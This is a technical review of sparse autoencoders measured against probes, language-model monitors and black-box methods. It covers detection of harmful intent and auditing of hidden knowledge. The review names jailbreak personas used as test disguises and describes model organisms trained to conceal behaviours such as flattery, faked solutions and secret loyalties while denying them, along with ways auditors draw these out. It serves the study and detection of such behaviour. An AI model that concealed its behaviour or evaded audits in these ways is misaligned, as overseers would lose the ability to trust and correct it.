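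The rule for choosing which cases to send to the language model can depend on the test data. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes by design, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be clearly low-stakes, and the rule would waste compute on easy cases. Fixed score thresholds avoid this problem.

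Two detectors can also be mixed at random. Take an invented probe with a cost of almost 0 and an error of 4%, and a language model with a cost of 100 and an error of 2%. Sending a random 60% of prompts to the language model costs 60 and gives an error of

$$0.4 \times 4\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 2.8\%.$$

A new detector that uses 60 units of compute and has an error of 3.5% is then a poor choice, even though it uses less compute than the language model and is more accurate than the probe. The frontier is therefore the lower convex hull of the points, which is the shape of a string pulled tight beneath them. This works only for measures that average over prompts, such as error rates. AUROC isn't such an average, so a straight line between two points on a plot of compute against AUROC doesn't represent a mixture anyone can build.

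Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding the best cascade at every budget. They start by sending all prompts to the language model and sort them by probe score. They then hand prompts to the probe from both ends. Let $L(i)$ be the error added by calling the $i$ lowest-scoring prompts harmless, and $R(j)$ the error added by calling the $j$ highest-scoring ones attacks. Since the two ends don't interfere, saving $i+j$ calls adds

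$$L(i) + R(j).$$

They replace each function with its convex hull and always take the step that adds the least error per call avoided. Early steps can reduce the error when the probe is right on inputs that the language model gets wrong. The thresholds should be chosen on validation data, like any other setting.

An SAE's training cost can go on the same plot. If each of $N$ tasks handles $Q$ queries and each query costs $q$ to run, the full cost per query is

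$$q + \frac{1}{Q}\left(\frac{C}{N}+m\right).$$

Training one Gemma Scope SAE takes an average of $3\times 10^{19}$ operations. If the SAE is used for a single task on conversations of 1,000 tokens, and we ignore $m$, spreading the training over 10 million conversations adds $3\times 10^{12}$ operations to each, about a fifth of what the 8B monitor needs. Over a billion conversations, it adds $3\times 10^{10}$, about 1/500 of what the monitor needs but still nearly 2,000 times what the attention probe needs. With heavy use, an SAE can therefore need much less compute than a language-model monitor, but it will still need more than a probe that reads the same activations.

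## Whether detecting known concepts is a fair test of discovery methods

Probing and steering tasks start from a named concept, such as fraud or baseball. Training an SAE doesn't require one, and many researchers value SAEs mainly for the chance of finding something nobody thought to look for. Researchers therefore disagree about how much it matters that dense probes outperformed SAEs in 2025. Much of the argument is about Smith and colleagues' study of harmful prompts.

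### The harmful-intent test

The team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also turned harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it, so that a classifier relying on violent vocabulary would raise false alarms. The final test used different collections and disguises.

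| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, an internal chat dataset, prompts that sound toxic but are not |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM" persona, role play as a television character, "cocky genius" persona, a computer-generated suffix | "Evil confidant" persona, a prompt by the jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Harmless disguises | Count the words, ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |

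Where there was a choice, weaker jailbreaks were used for training and stronger ones for the test. All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

To give the SAEs a fair chance, the team fine-tuned the public SAEs on conversations and trained new ones from scratch on chat data, in case the public ones had missed concepts specific to chatbots. The new ones did about as well as the fine-tuned ones. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

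Dense probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. The researchers then tried sets of 2 to 50 latents. Five or more closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. But these small sets did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

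An AUROC of 0.999 means that the dense probe misranked about one positive-negative pair in a thousand, so the SAE probes could not visibly outperform it. Showing that SAEs generalise better would have required a distribution shift that dense probes handle badly.

Cleaning the data with an SAE, which the team admitted "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", may have contributed to that ceiling. One of the best latents in an early run responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned prompts might have learned to look for question marks and then failed on the new collections. That failure would have shown that the SAE helped the dense probe through the cleaning, though not that the SAE probe was a better classifier. The SAE might deserve only a little credit for this, since ordinary probes have exposed similar faults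 in other datasets.

### Reasons a good SAE might lose

Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones.

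An idealised case shows how this could happen. Suppose a request counts as harmful when the sum of $n$ equally strong, independent concepts is above average, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each. A sparse probe may use only $k$ of them. If the sums follow a normal distribution, its AUROC is

$$\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}}.$$

With $n=20$ and $k=20$, this is 1. With $n=200$ and $k=20$, it is 0.64, while a dense probe that adds up all 200 concepts can still reach 1. The perfect SAE does worse because of the limit on $k$. In the real study, 20 latents did far better than 0.64, so harmful intent is less scattered than in this example. Milder scattering could still explain a small gap, especially if the new disguises relied on concepts outside the chosen 20.

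Another objection is that an SAE discards part of each activation, so its latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. One commenter in the same discussion as Marks concluded that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. This goes too far, because a linear probe doesn't use all the information in an activation. Suppose a concept is present whenever some number $x$ in the activation is above 1 or below −1. No linear probe on $x$ can separate these cases from the ones in between. But two latents,

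$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1),$$

have a positive sum exactly when the concept is present. An SAE probe can therefore beat a linear probe in principle. The objection does explain why nobody should expect it to when the linear probe is already nearly perfect.

The same commenter suggested that the model might have its own notion of harm, similar but not identical to the datasets'. A probe trained on the labels learns the datasets' notion. An SAE might find the model's notion instead, and would then score lower on the labels despite having discovered something real about the model. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, instead of the labels. However, a dense probe trained on refusals would have the same advantages as one trained on labels. A more informative test would train both the dense and SAE probes on the dataset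 labels, then compare how well they predict refusals on prompts where the label and the model's behaviour disagree.

There is some evidence that a probe can rely on different features from the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B, in a setting where the prompt told the model to lie. They listed the 100 SAE latents whose directions best matched the probe's, and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 latents were on both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Averaged over five reruns, removing a group of latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing the same number at random changed 1.0%. Part of the difference between 10.5% and 5.9% is expected,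 because the researchers chose the shared latents for their influence on the answer. The small overlap is better evidence for the commenter's premise that probes and models can use different features. It doesn't support the claim that an SAE would have picked out the model's features unaided, because the researchers needed the model's answers to find them.

### Why the gap still counts against SAEs

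Nanda told Marks that researchers had originally hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. He thought a complete and crisp breakdown should have done better at detecting harmful intent, whatever the reason for the failure. Marks accepted that people who had wanted to make models safe by listing everything the models represent should now be considerably less optimistic, although he himself had only ever treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering.

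Smith and colleagues gave four possible explanations for the gap:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in the model's own terms.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

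The team suspected a mixture of explanations. Better training might fix muddled or missing concepts. The first explanation is more troubling for SAEs if people want to detect harm and the dictionary offers no clean way to do it. It would be less troubling if harmful intent were just a vague category that depends on who labels it, but then it would be odd for a dense probe to generalise so well to other datasets.

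One of the team's results separates the dictionary's quality from the limit on the number of latents. They trained dense probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, which draws on every active latent. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. With fine-tuned SAEs, the loss under shift was 0.039. The SAEs were therefore discarding something that mattered for unfamiliar prompts, and Marks's objection to sparse probes doesn't explain that loss.

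The study is strong evidence against choosing these SAEs to detect harmful intent, and moderate evidence that their dictionaries were incomplete. It is weak evidence about discovery, because the team never tested whether the SAEs could find concepts that hadn't been named in advance. Nanda wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs seemed to be in generating hypotheses and discovery, but he was unsure whether that was enough to make them the field's central focus.

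### Acting on known concepts and finding unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used this distinction to explain more generally when SAEs help. Concept detection and steering start with a concept that someone supplies, while hypothesis generation has to produce one, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. The concept is "unknown" only in that the researcher can't say beforehand which one answers the question, and it may turn out to be as familiar as surprise. They argue that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts and aren't a reason to avoid SAEs for discovery.

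Their best argument is that a latent's errors matter less for finding hypotheses than for detection. If a latent is active on only 60% of the headlines that express surprise, a detector built on it misses the other 40%. But a researcher looking for hypotheses can read the label "expresses surprise", have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise, and check whether those marks predict clicks. The latent is no longer needed by then, so its unreliability doesn't matter. If the label was wrong or the pattern was a fluke, the check will show it.

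That check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for surprise, the researcher never sees that hypothesis. The missing directions that hurt SAEs in the harmful-intent study could therefore also hurt them in discovery, where the problem would be harder to notice.

The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones also separates good results from bad ones less cleanly than it implies. Finding faults in a dataset is discovery, and ordinary probes did that too. Investigators in the auditing game were also looking for something unknown, and searching the training data was a strong rival method there. One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite is Anthropic's work on how a language model composes text. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended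 in that word. Peng and colleagues report that follow-up interventions confirmed the finding, but they don't mention any rival method that had been tried and had failed to find it. They also accept that some readers will think the important problems involve acting on known concepts.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The other success is a method for generating hypotheses that has been properly tested against rival methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and comes from largely the same team as the position paper. The method starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and click rates. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and trains a small SAE on the embeddings without using the outcome. A regression then selects a fixed number of latents that predict the outcome.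 Finally, a language model compares texts on which each selected latent is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and writes a label for the latent. Each label is a hypothesis, such as "headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer clicks".

The labels have to inherit the latents' predictive power. Let $Z$ be 1 when a latent is active on a text and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the labelled concept is present. Suppose the outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, and let $S$ be the difference in the average of $Y$ between texts with and without the feature. The team proved that

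$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Precision and recall measure how often the latent and the concept occur together, as a share of the texts where one of them occurs. Suppose a latent has $S=0.30$ and its label agrees with it 90% of the time by both measures. If both are absent from at least 95% of texts, the right-hand side is at most $0.10/0.95\approx0.105$, so the label's own $S$ is at least 0.19. A precise label on a predictive latent will therefore be a usable hypothesis.

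Movva and colleagues tested the method on planted and real targets. For the planted targets, they marked an article or a bill as positive if it belonged to any topic in a set of five or fifteen, then checked which topics each method recovered. For the real targets, they asked what predicts headline clicks, restaurant ratings and the party of a speaker in the US Congress. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the researchers counted those that remained significant on held-out data in a joint regression, with a correction for testing 20 at once. In the table below, recovery is the F1 score for matching the planted topics, averaged over three tasks.

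| Method | Recovery | Significant, out of 60 | Language-model cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.57 | 45 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic, which clusters embeddings | 0.51 | 23 | $0.19 |
| NLParam, which labels units of a supervised network | 0.21 | 24 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with examples | 0.17 | 20 | $11.02 |

The comparison is careful. Every method had the same embeddings, and the language-model baselines could use up to 50 times as much money and time as the SAE method. The costs in the table cover only calls to language models, not the training of the SAE, but training adds little because the SAE has only about a thousand latents. On the speeches, the whole SAE method took 18 minutes, including training on one graphics processor, so it avoids the large one-off cost of a suite like Gemma Scope. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also tests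 versions that replace the SAE with other sources of features and keep the rest of the pipeline. The best of these gave 30 significant hypotheses, against 45 with the SAE, and its labels fitted the features less well (an F1 score of 0.64 against 0.84). This is good evidence that the SAE itself contributed something.

The comparison was less even for HypoGeniC, which ran with its default settings and so used the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything, while the SAE method had GPT-4o write its hypotheses. The planted targets also suited unsupervised methods, because the team chose the most frequent topics in each collection, and a dictionary is likely to learn common topics first. BERTopic was close behind on these tasks. Counting significant hypotheses favours methods that produce many distinct ones, which is reasonable for discovery but doesn't measure predictive accuracy. On restaurant ratings,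 HypoGeniC predicted slightly better, though largely by restating the task in hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

Later work has challenged the result. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them using code. ExperiGen had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons and improved on earlier hypothesis generators, including the SAE method, by 6–17%. All the methods used the same open language model to propose hypotheses. Some of ExperiGen's hypotheses depend on how a comment ranks within its thread, which an SAE that processes one comment at a time can't represent, however well it is trained. However, the paper measured accuracy, not the number of separate findings, and an agent that runs its own experiments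 probably needs more compute than a method that uses a language model only to label and check its features.

SAEs make it easy to control for variables such as topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model can select the latents. For instance, a researcher could ask which concepts predict clicks among headlines on the same topic. A prompted baseline should then receive the topics too, or it will use up hypotheses on topic differences that the SAE method controls for.

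### Finding differences and correlations

Discovery methods can also compare two sets of texts when there is no outcome to predict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 sparse autoencoder latents were active on each. To compare chatbots, they looked for latents that were active more often on one chatbot's answers than on another's. Nanda and Lewis Smith, who worked on the harmful-intent study, are co-authors.

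The baseline was a language model that listed the differences between pairs of answers and then summarised or grouped them. Each method could propose up to ten hypotheses, and a language-model judge checked every answer for each proposed property. The SAE's hypotheses corresponded to larger verified differences on average. For example, the SAE found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. The baseline also used 2–8 times as many language-model tokens, though this comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the SAE.

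*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports results less favourable to the SAE method. It compares an adapted version of the same SAE pipeline with one in which a language model extracts differences, groups them by similarity and summarises each group. The researchers modified both pipelines, and gave the SAE method the user's prompts as well as the answers. The advantage that Jiang and colleagues measured may therefore depend on how well researchers build the baseline, as it did in the probing studies.

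A second task for Jiang and colleagues was to find properties that occur together for no obvious reason. They hid texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of ordinary documents. For each pair of latents they computed

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts on which latent $i$ is active and $p(i,j)$ the share on which both are. The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for two that always occur together. With invented numbers, if each of two latents is active on 10 of 1,000 texts and they overlap on 8, the score is $\ln 80/(-\ln 0.008)\approx 0.91$. They then dropped pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", which one would expect to find together.

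The SAE method recovered the planted combinations. The baseline, a language model that read 1,000 texts at a time and had to name up to ten correlations, found them in only some of ten shuffled orders. The language model had to notice and count rare patterns in a single reading, while the SAE pipeline did the counting in code. A fairer baseline would have a language model list the properties of each text and then apply the SAE pipeline's formula to the lists. That would take many more tokens, but it would show whether the SAE method's advantage came from its dictionary or from the counting.

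The same method also led to the discovery of a correlation that nobody had planted. In the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model, math prompts were correlated with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase in answers to math questions, and that it also did so for some programming questions. The language-model baseline had missed the correlation. The example is persuasive because anyone can check it without an SAE, but a single example can't show how often such searches succeed.

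### Designing a fair discovery test

None of these studies settles whether SAEs are better at discovery than a well-built alternative, but they show what a test would need.

Nobody who tunes or runs a method should know what the target is, or they may adjust the method until it appears. The organisers can plant a property, as in the emoji example, or withhold a real finding. *Before the Action* (2026) tests language models on withheld findings, using 988 cases from six fields. The researchers rewrote each source document to describe what was known before its conclusion, and kept the conclusion as the reference answer. However, a language model may have seen the original document during training, so planted properties are safer. They should include some rare properties, some that concern style and some that depend on relations between texts, so that the targets don't all favour one method.

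Baselines should get the same texts, the same language model for writing hypotheses and the same number of guesses as the SAE pipeline. At least one should be a language model that reads the texts directly, with code doing the counting. Another should be the same pipeline with clusters or principal components in place of the SAE. The first baseline shows whether people need an SAE for the task, and the second shows whether the SAE's dictionary contributes anything.

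Whoever scores the hypotheses shouldn't know which method wrote them. Removing the methods' names isn't enough, since Jiang and colleagues noticed that SAE hypotheses tended to be specific ("asking clarifying question") and the language model's more general ("flawed reasoning"). An editor could rewrite all of them in one style and shuffle them. Judges can then compare pairs, as in *Before the Action*, which found that pairwise comparison separated 15 language models more finely than marking against a rubric. Its researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking with a model that allows for ties:

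$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

Each $\pi$ is a method's strength, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With strengths of 2 and 1 and $\nu=0.5$, the stronger method wins 54% of comparisons, the weaker wins 27%, and the rest are ties. Hypotheses still need to be checked on held-out data, because judges may prefer a false hypothesis that is well written.

The most useful figure for judging whether SAEs belong in the toolkit is the number of verified targets that only the SAE found.

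### Results that would settle the argument

Four of the disagreements could be resolved by experiments that researchers already know how to run.

| Disputed question | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does losing under shift mean that the dictionary is poor? | Build artificial activations from known concepts, add a misleading cue to the training data, and compare a sparse probe on the true concepts with a dense probe | If the true concepts win, the real loss points to faulty SAEs. If they lose, this kind of test can't judge a dictionary. |
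| Did the SAEs find the model's notion of harm instead of the labellers'? | Train both probes on labels and predict refusals where the label and the model's behaviour disagree | The claim gains support only if the SAE probe predicts those refusals better. |
| Did cleaning the data with SAEs decide the result? | Have separate people clean the original data with SAEs, with ordinary probes and by reading samples, then train a dense probe on each version | Any gain for the SAE version under shift is the SAE's contribution as a debugging tool. |
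| Do SAEs discover things that language models miss? | Run the blind test with planted targets and equal budgets | If the SAE finds verified targets that all the rivals missed, the argument for discovery holds up. If it adds none, that argument fails for the kinds of target tested. |

The artificial-activation experiment needs the least compute, since Chanin has already built a perfect SAE by hand from known directions for a different test. The blind discovery test matters most to anyone deciding whether to train SAEs for a new model. It would need repeating, because the competing language-model method improves with each better language model.

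## Building strong black-box baselines for hidden-knowledge tasks

Researchers can also use planted targets to test whether a method uncovers something that a model conceals. In a hidden-knowledge task, they train a model to know a fact or have a habit, and also train it to deny this when asked. They then compare how well different methods reveal the secret. A model given a known hidden behaviour for testing is called a model organism.

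On hidden-knowledge tasks, a white-box method has to beat black-box querying. These tasks seem to suit interpretability, because the model has to represent the secret somewhere to act on it and nobody can trust its own account of itself, but a secret that never affected the model's output would hardly matter. If it does affect the output, someone who asks the right questions may find it without looking inside the model. Asking the model once what its secret is would be a weak baseline, because the researchers trained it to refuse exactly that question.

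### Three planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave models three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" but never stating it. Another follows an encoded instruction that comes with each request and never reveals it. A third gives answers that suit a female user (or a male user, in a second version) but denies knowing the user's gender.

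A smaller language model acted as the investigator. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one exchange with the model that had the secret. It then made one guess at the word or the gender, or five guesses at the instruction. Each method added something to what the investigator saw. The table shows the results when the exchange was an attempt to make the model state its secret. The word and gender columns give the percentage of correct guesses. The middle column gives a rating, out of 100, of how close the best guess was in meaning to the actual instruction.

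| What the investigator saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply and logit lens words | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Reply and the words most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Reply and SAE latent descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Reply and a second reply whose opening words were supplied | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Reply and a message the model wrote in the user's role | 7 | 97 | 98 |

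The middle three methods are white-box and the last two are black-box. For the SAE, the researchers ranked latents by their average activity multiplied by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of text on which a latent is active. A latent active on one token in a thousand gets ten times the weight of one active on half of all tokens. This keeps latents that respond to almost everything off the list.

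Two black-box methods helped the investigator guess the gender more accurately than the SAE descriptions, which reached 87%. Supplying the opening words of the reply for the model to continue reached 95%. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation reached 98%, perhaps because training had taught the model to keep the secret only in the assistant's role. With the reply alone, the investigator did no better than chance, so if that had been the only baseline, the SAE result would have looked like strong evidence for reading a model's internals.

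White-box methods did best in the word game when the investigator saw an ordinary request for a hint. The hint alone led to the right word 42% of the time, and adding the logit lens, the most similar words or the words closest to the SAE latents raised this to 84–85%. But the team ran the black-box methods only on the direct questions, so the baseline here was a single hint, and anyone who wanted the word would ask for more. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable language model might uncover the secrets by talking to the models at length. The 85% is therefore good evidence that the word can be read from the activations, but weak evidence that finding it requires access to them.

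### Choices that make the baseline strong

How many queries the investigator gets matters a great deal, and so does how they are spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model shows its habit on 5% of topics and never on the others. Fifty answers to one prompt find the habit only if that prompt happens to be on the right topic, so the chance is 5%. One answer to each of fifty prompts on different topics finds it with probability

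$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

If the habit instead appeared at random in 5% of answers to any prompt, both plans would have the same 92% chance. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of habit to expect should therefore vary the prompts before sampling any one prompt repeatedly.

More samples help only if the investigator can tell which answer to believe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied secrets that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid or distort certain political topics, but Alibaba's Qwen3 models sometimes answer correctly, so they must hold the knowledge. The researchers took ten answers to each question and scored them both individually and together, with the combined score counting a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted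 it. This scoring relied on a list of true facts, which a real investigator doesn't have. If six of ten answers repeat a falsehood and three state the truth, a majority vote returns the falsehood.

The most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, to put examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and to fine-tune the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects. None of these removed every false answer. Steering the activations towards truthfulness worked less well. The examples in the prompt were 16 correct answers that the same model had given to other questions, and adding more did not necessarily help. In the study of planted secrets, a similar approach barely improved on asking directly, so researchers should test it on each kind of secret.

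Fine-tuning can be a baseline even though nobody has examples of the secret to train on, because honest answers about other things are easy to collect and the method doesn't require inspecting activations. It belongs in the comparison whenever the investigator may change the model's weights, as anyone training an SAE on the model usually can. It may not be an option for someone outside the company that made the model.

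Cywiński and colleagues count supplying the start of a reply and having the model continue plain text as black-box methods because they only put text in and take text out, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either. A paper should state which of them it used. If these methods beat an SAE, reading activations wasn't necessary to find the secret, but a member of the public might still have been unable to find it.

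Researchers need to tune black-box prompts, like any other method, on data separate from the test set. Casademunt and colleagues tuned on ten questions and tested on 90 others. They also point out that their choice of questions affects which method does best. They kept questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. They expect that deleting the direction associated with refusal, found in the models' activations, would easily have done best if they had kept only questions that the models always refuse.

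### Automated investigators

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, an automated investigator can follow up clues, because it is a language model that chooses each question after reading the last answer. It can also repeat an investigation many times from scratch, which human investigators can't do once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such an investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with chats that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in all.

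The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In every configuration it could chat with the target and had at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if another language model judged one of them correct. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it write the start of the model's reply, have the model write as the user, or have the model continue plain text did not help (34.5–35.0%). The team then added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for these same techniques and returned all the answers at once. Success rose to 51.6% for reply openings, 53.2% for writing as the user and 58.0% for plain text, making these the three best tools in the study. The access to the model was the same, so the gain came from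 how the investigator used it.

None of the white-box tools did as well. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The best white-box tools were another form of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. With an SAE, the investigator found one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But it found the same behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with the helper's reply openings and plain-text prompts. That target was one of the 12 on which the team had developed its tools.

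The black-box techniques were handicapped because the training against confession used prompts and reply openings, so the targets had learnt to resist some of the techniques that won. The white-box tools were handicapped too. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools all read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to ask. The 25,000-token limit also excluded tool output, so one call to the helper could return many answers from the target while using little of the limit. A closer test would run the SAE on the prompts that the helper wrote. If the SAE still added nothing, the choice of texts could no longer explain its failure.

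Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator agent often had useful evidence but failed to reach the correct answer. In one model, the SAE latents concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the secret, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. It also misread black-box evidence from Petri, an automated auditing program. Petri's summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, and the investigator mistook it for flattery. A weak result with such an agent may therefore be due to the agent as much as to the tool.

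### The same terms for both sides

If the white-box investigator has a better model, more questions or more guesses than the black-box baseline, we can't attribute its success to the activations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. The investigator saw the model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to others. Every version of the investigator had the same ten inputs, the same language models to infer and apply the rule, and the same instructions, so only the added information differed.

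The experiment also varied how reliably the models explained their own answers. Some models had learnt to explain their answers correctly, some had learnt no explanations, and some had learnt to cite fields that the rule didn't use. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanation trained | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
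|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Nothing, but a program searches over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The only white-box methods that helped reliably were gradients, which measure how strongly each field affects the answer, and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients. When the model explained itself correctly, its explanation beat them both. If Zhong and colleagues had tested only models that explained themselves correctly and left out the explanations, relevance patching would have seemed to add six points, even though asking the model to explain itself would have gained those points too.

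They call this problem the elicitation confounder and put a limit on it. Let $D$ be the answers the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Write $A$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor without the tool, and $A_W$ for the accuracy of the best one that also sees $W$. Extra information can't make the best predictor worse, and the most it can add is

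$$A_W-A\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the answer beyond $D$, $V$ and $X$. A tool that provides 0.02 nats can improve the best predictor by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.10$, or ten points, and a tool that only repeats the transcript can't improve it at all. But real investigators aren't the best possible predictors, so a tool can help them by presenting what was already in the transcript more clearly. In that case, a better prompt or a stronger investigator might provide the same help.

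The last row of the table shows how much prior information helps. The program uses no activations. It collects decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them, so it knows from the start that the rule is a tree. With misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, and overall it did about as well as plain gradients. Anyone comparing methods should record what each investigator knows at the start and give them all the same hint, because the hint can decide the result. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served, and that models without the loyalty training produced no false detections.

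The number of queries matters too. With only three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led the plain investigator by about ten points, except where the model's explanations were correct, and the lead shrank as the number of answers grew. Showing results for several numbers of queries serves the same purpose as a learning curve for labels. The prompts used by white-box tools should also count as queries, because any text used to read activations could also have been used as a question.

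Black-box and white-box methods need the same investigator, but that may not be enough for a fair comparison, because a small investigator favours methods whose output is easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues used investigators of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and for two of the secrets they had to split long white-box readings into stages so that the investigator could process them. A reply that states the secret needs no such splitting. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between useful evidence and correct answers may narrow as agents improve, so a comparison made with a small model is worth repeating with the strongest one available.

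### How the secret got into the model

The way researchers train a model organism can make its secret unrealistically easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models almost entirely on text related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look far too good at the word game. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

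In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained versions of each quirk in seven ways. Some versions learnt from demonstrations and some from documents, as in AuditBench, while others learnt from pairs of answers with one marked as better. For the most realistic version, the researchers changed less than 2.5% of the data in one of the model's original training stages, so that the model learnt the quirk along with everything else in that stage.

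A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of a common reference. How easily the quirk could be read from the activations still varied widely, and the most realistic version was usually among the hardest. The order of difficulty changed across quirks, methods and the two base models. Changing only the source of the training data also shifted the scores, but reordering the data changed little for the one quirk the team tested this on.

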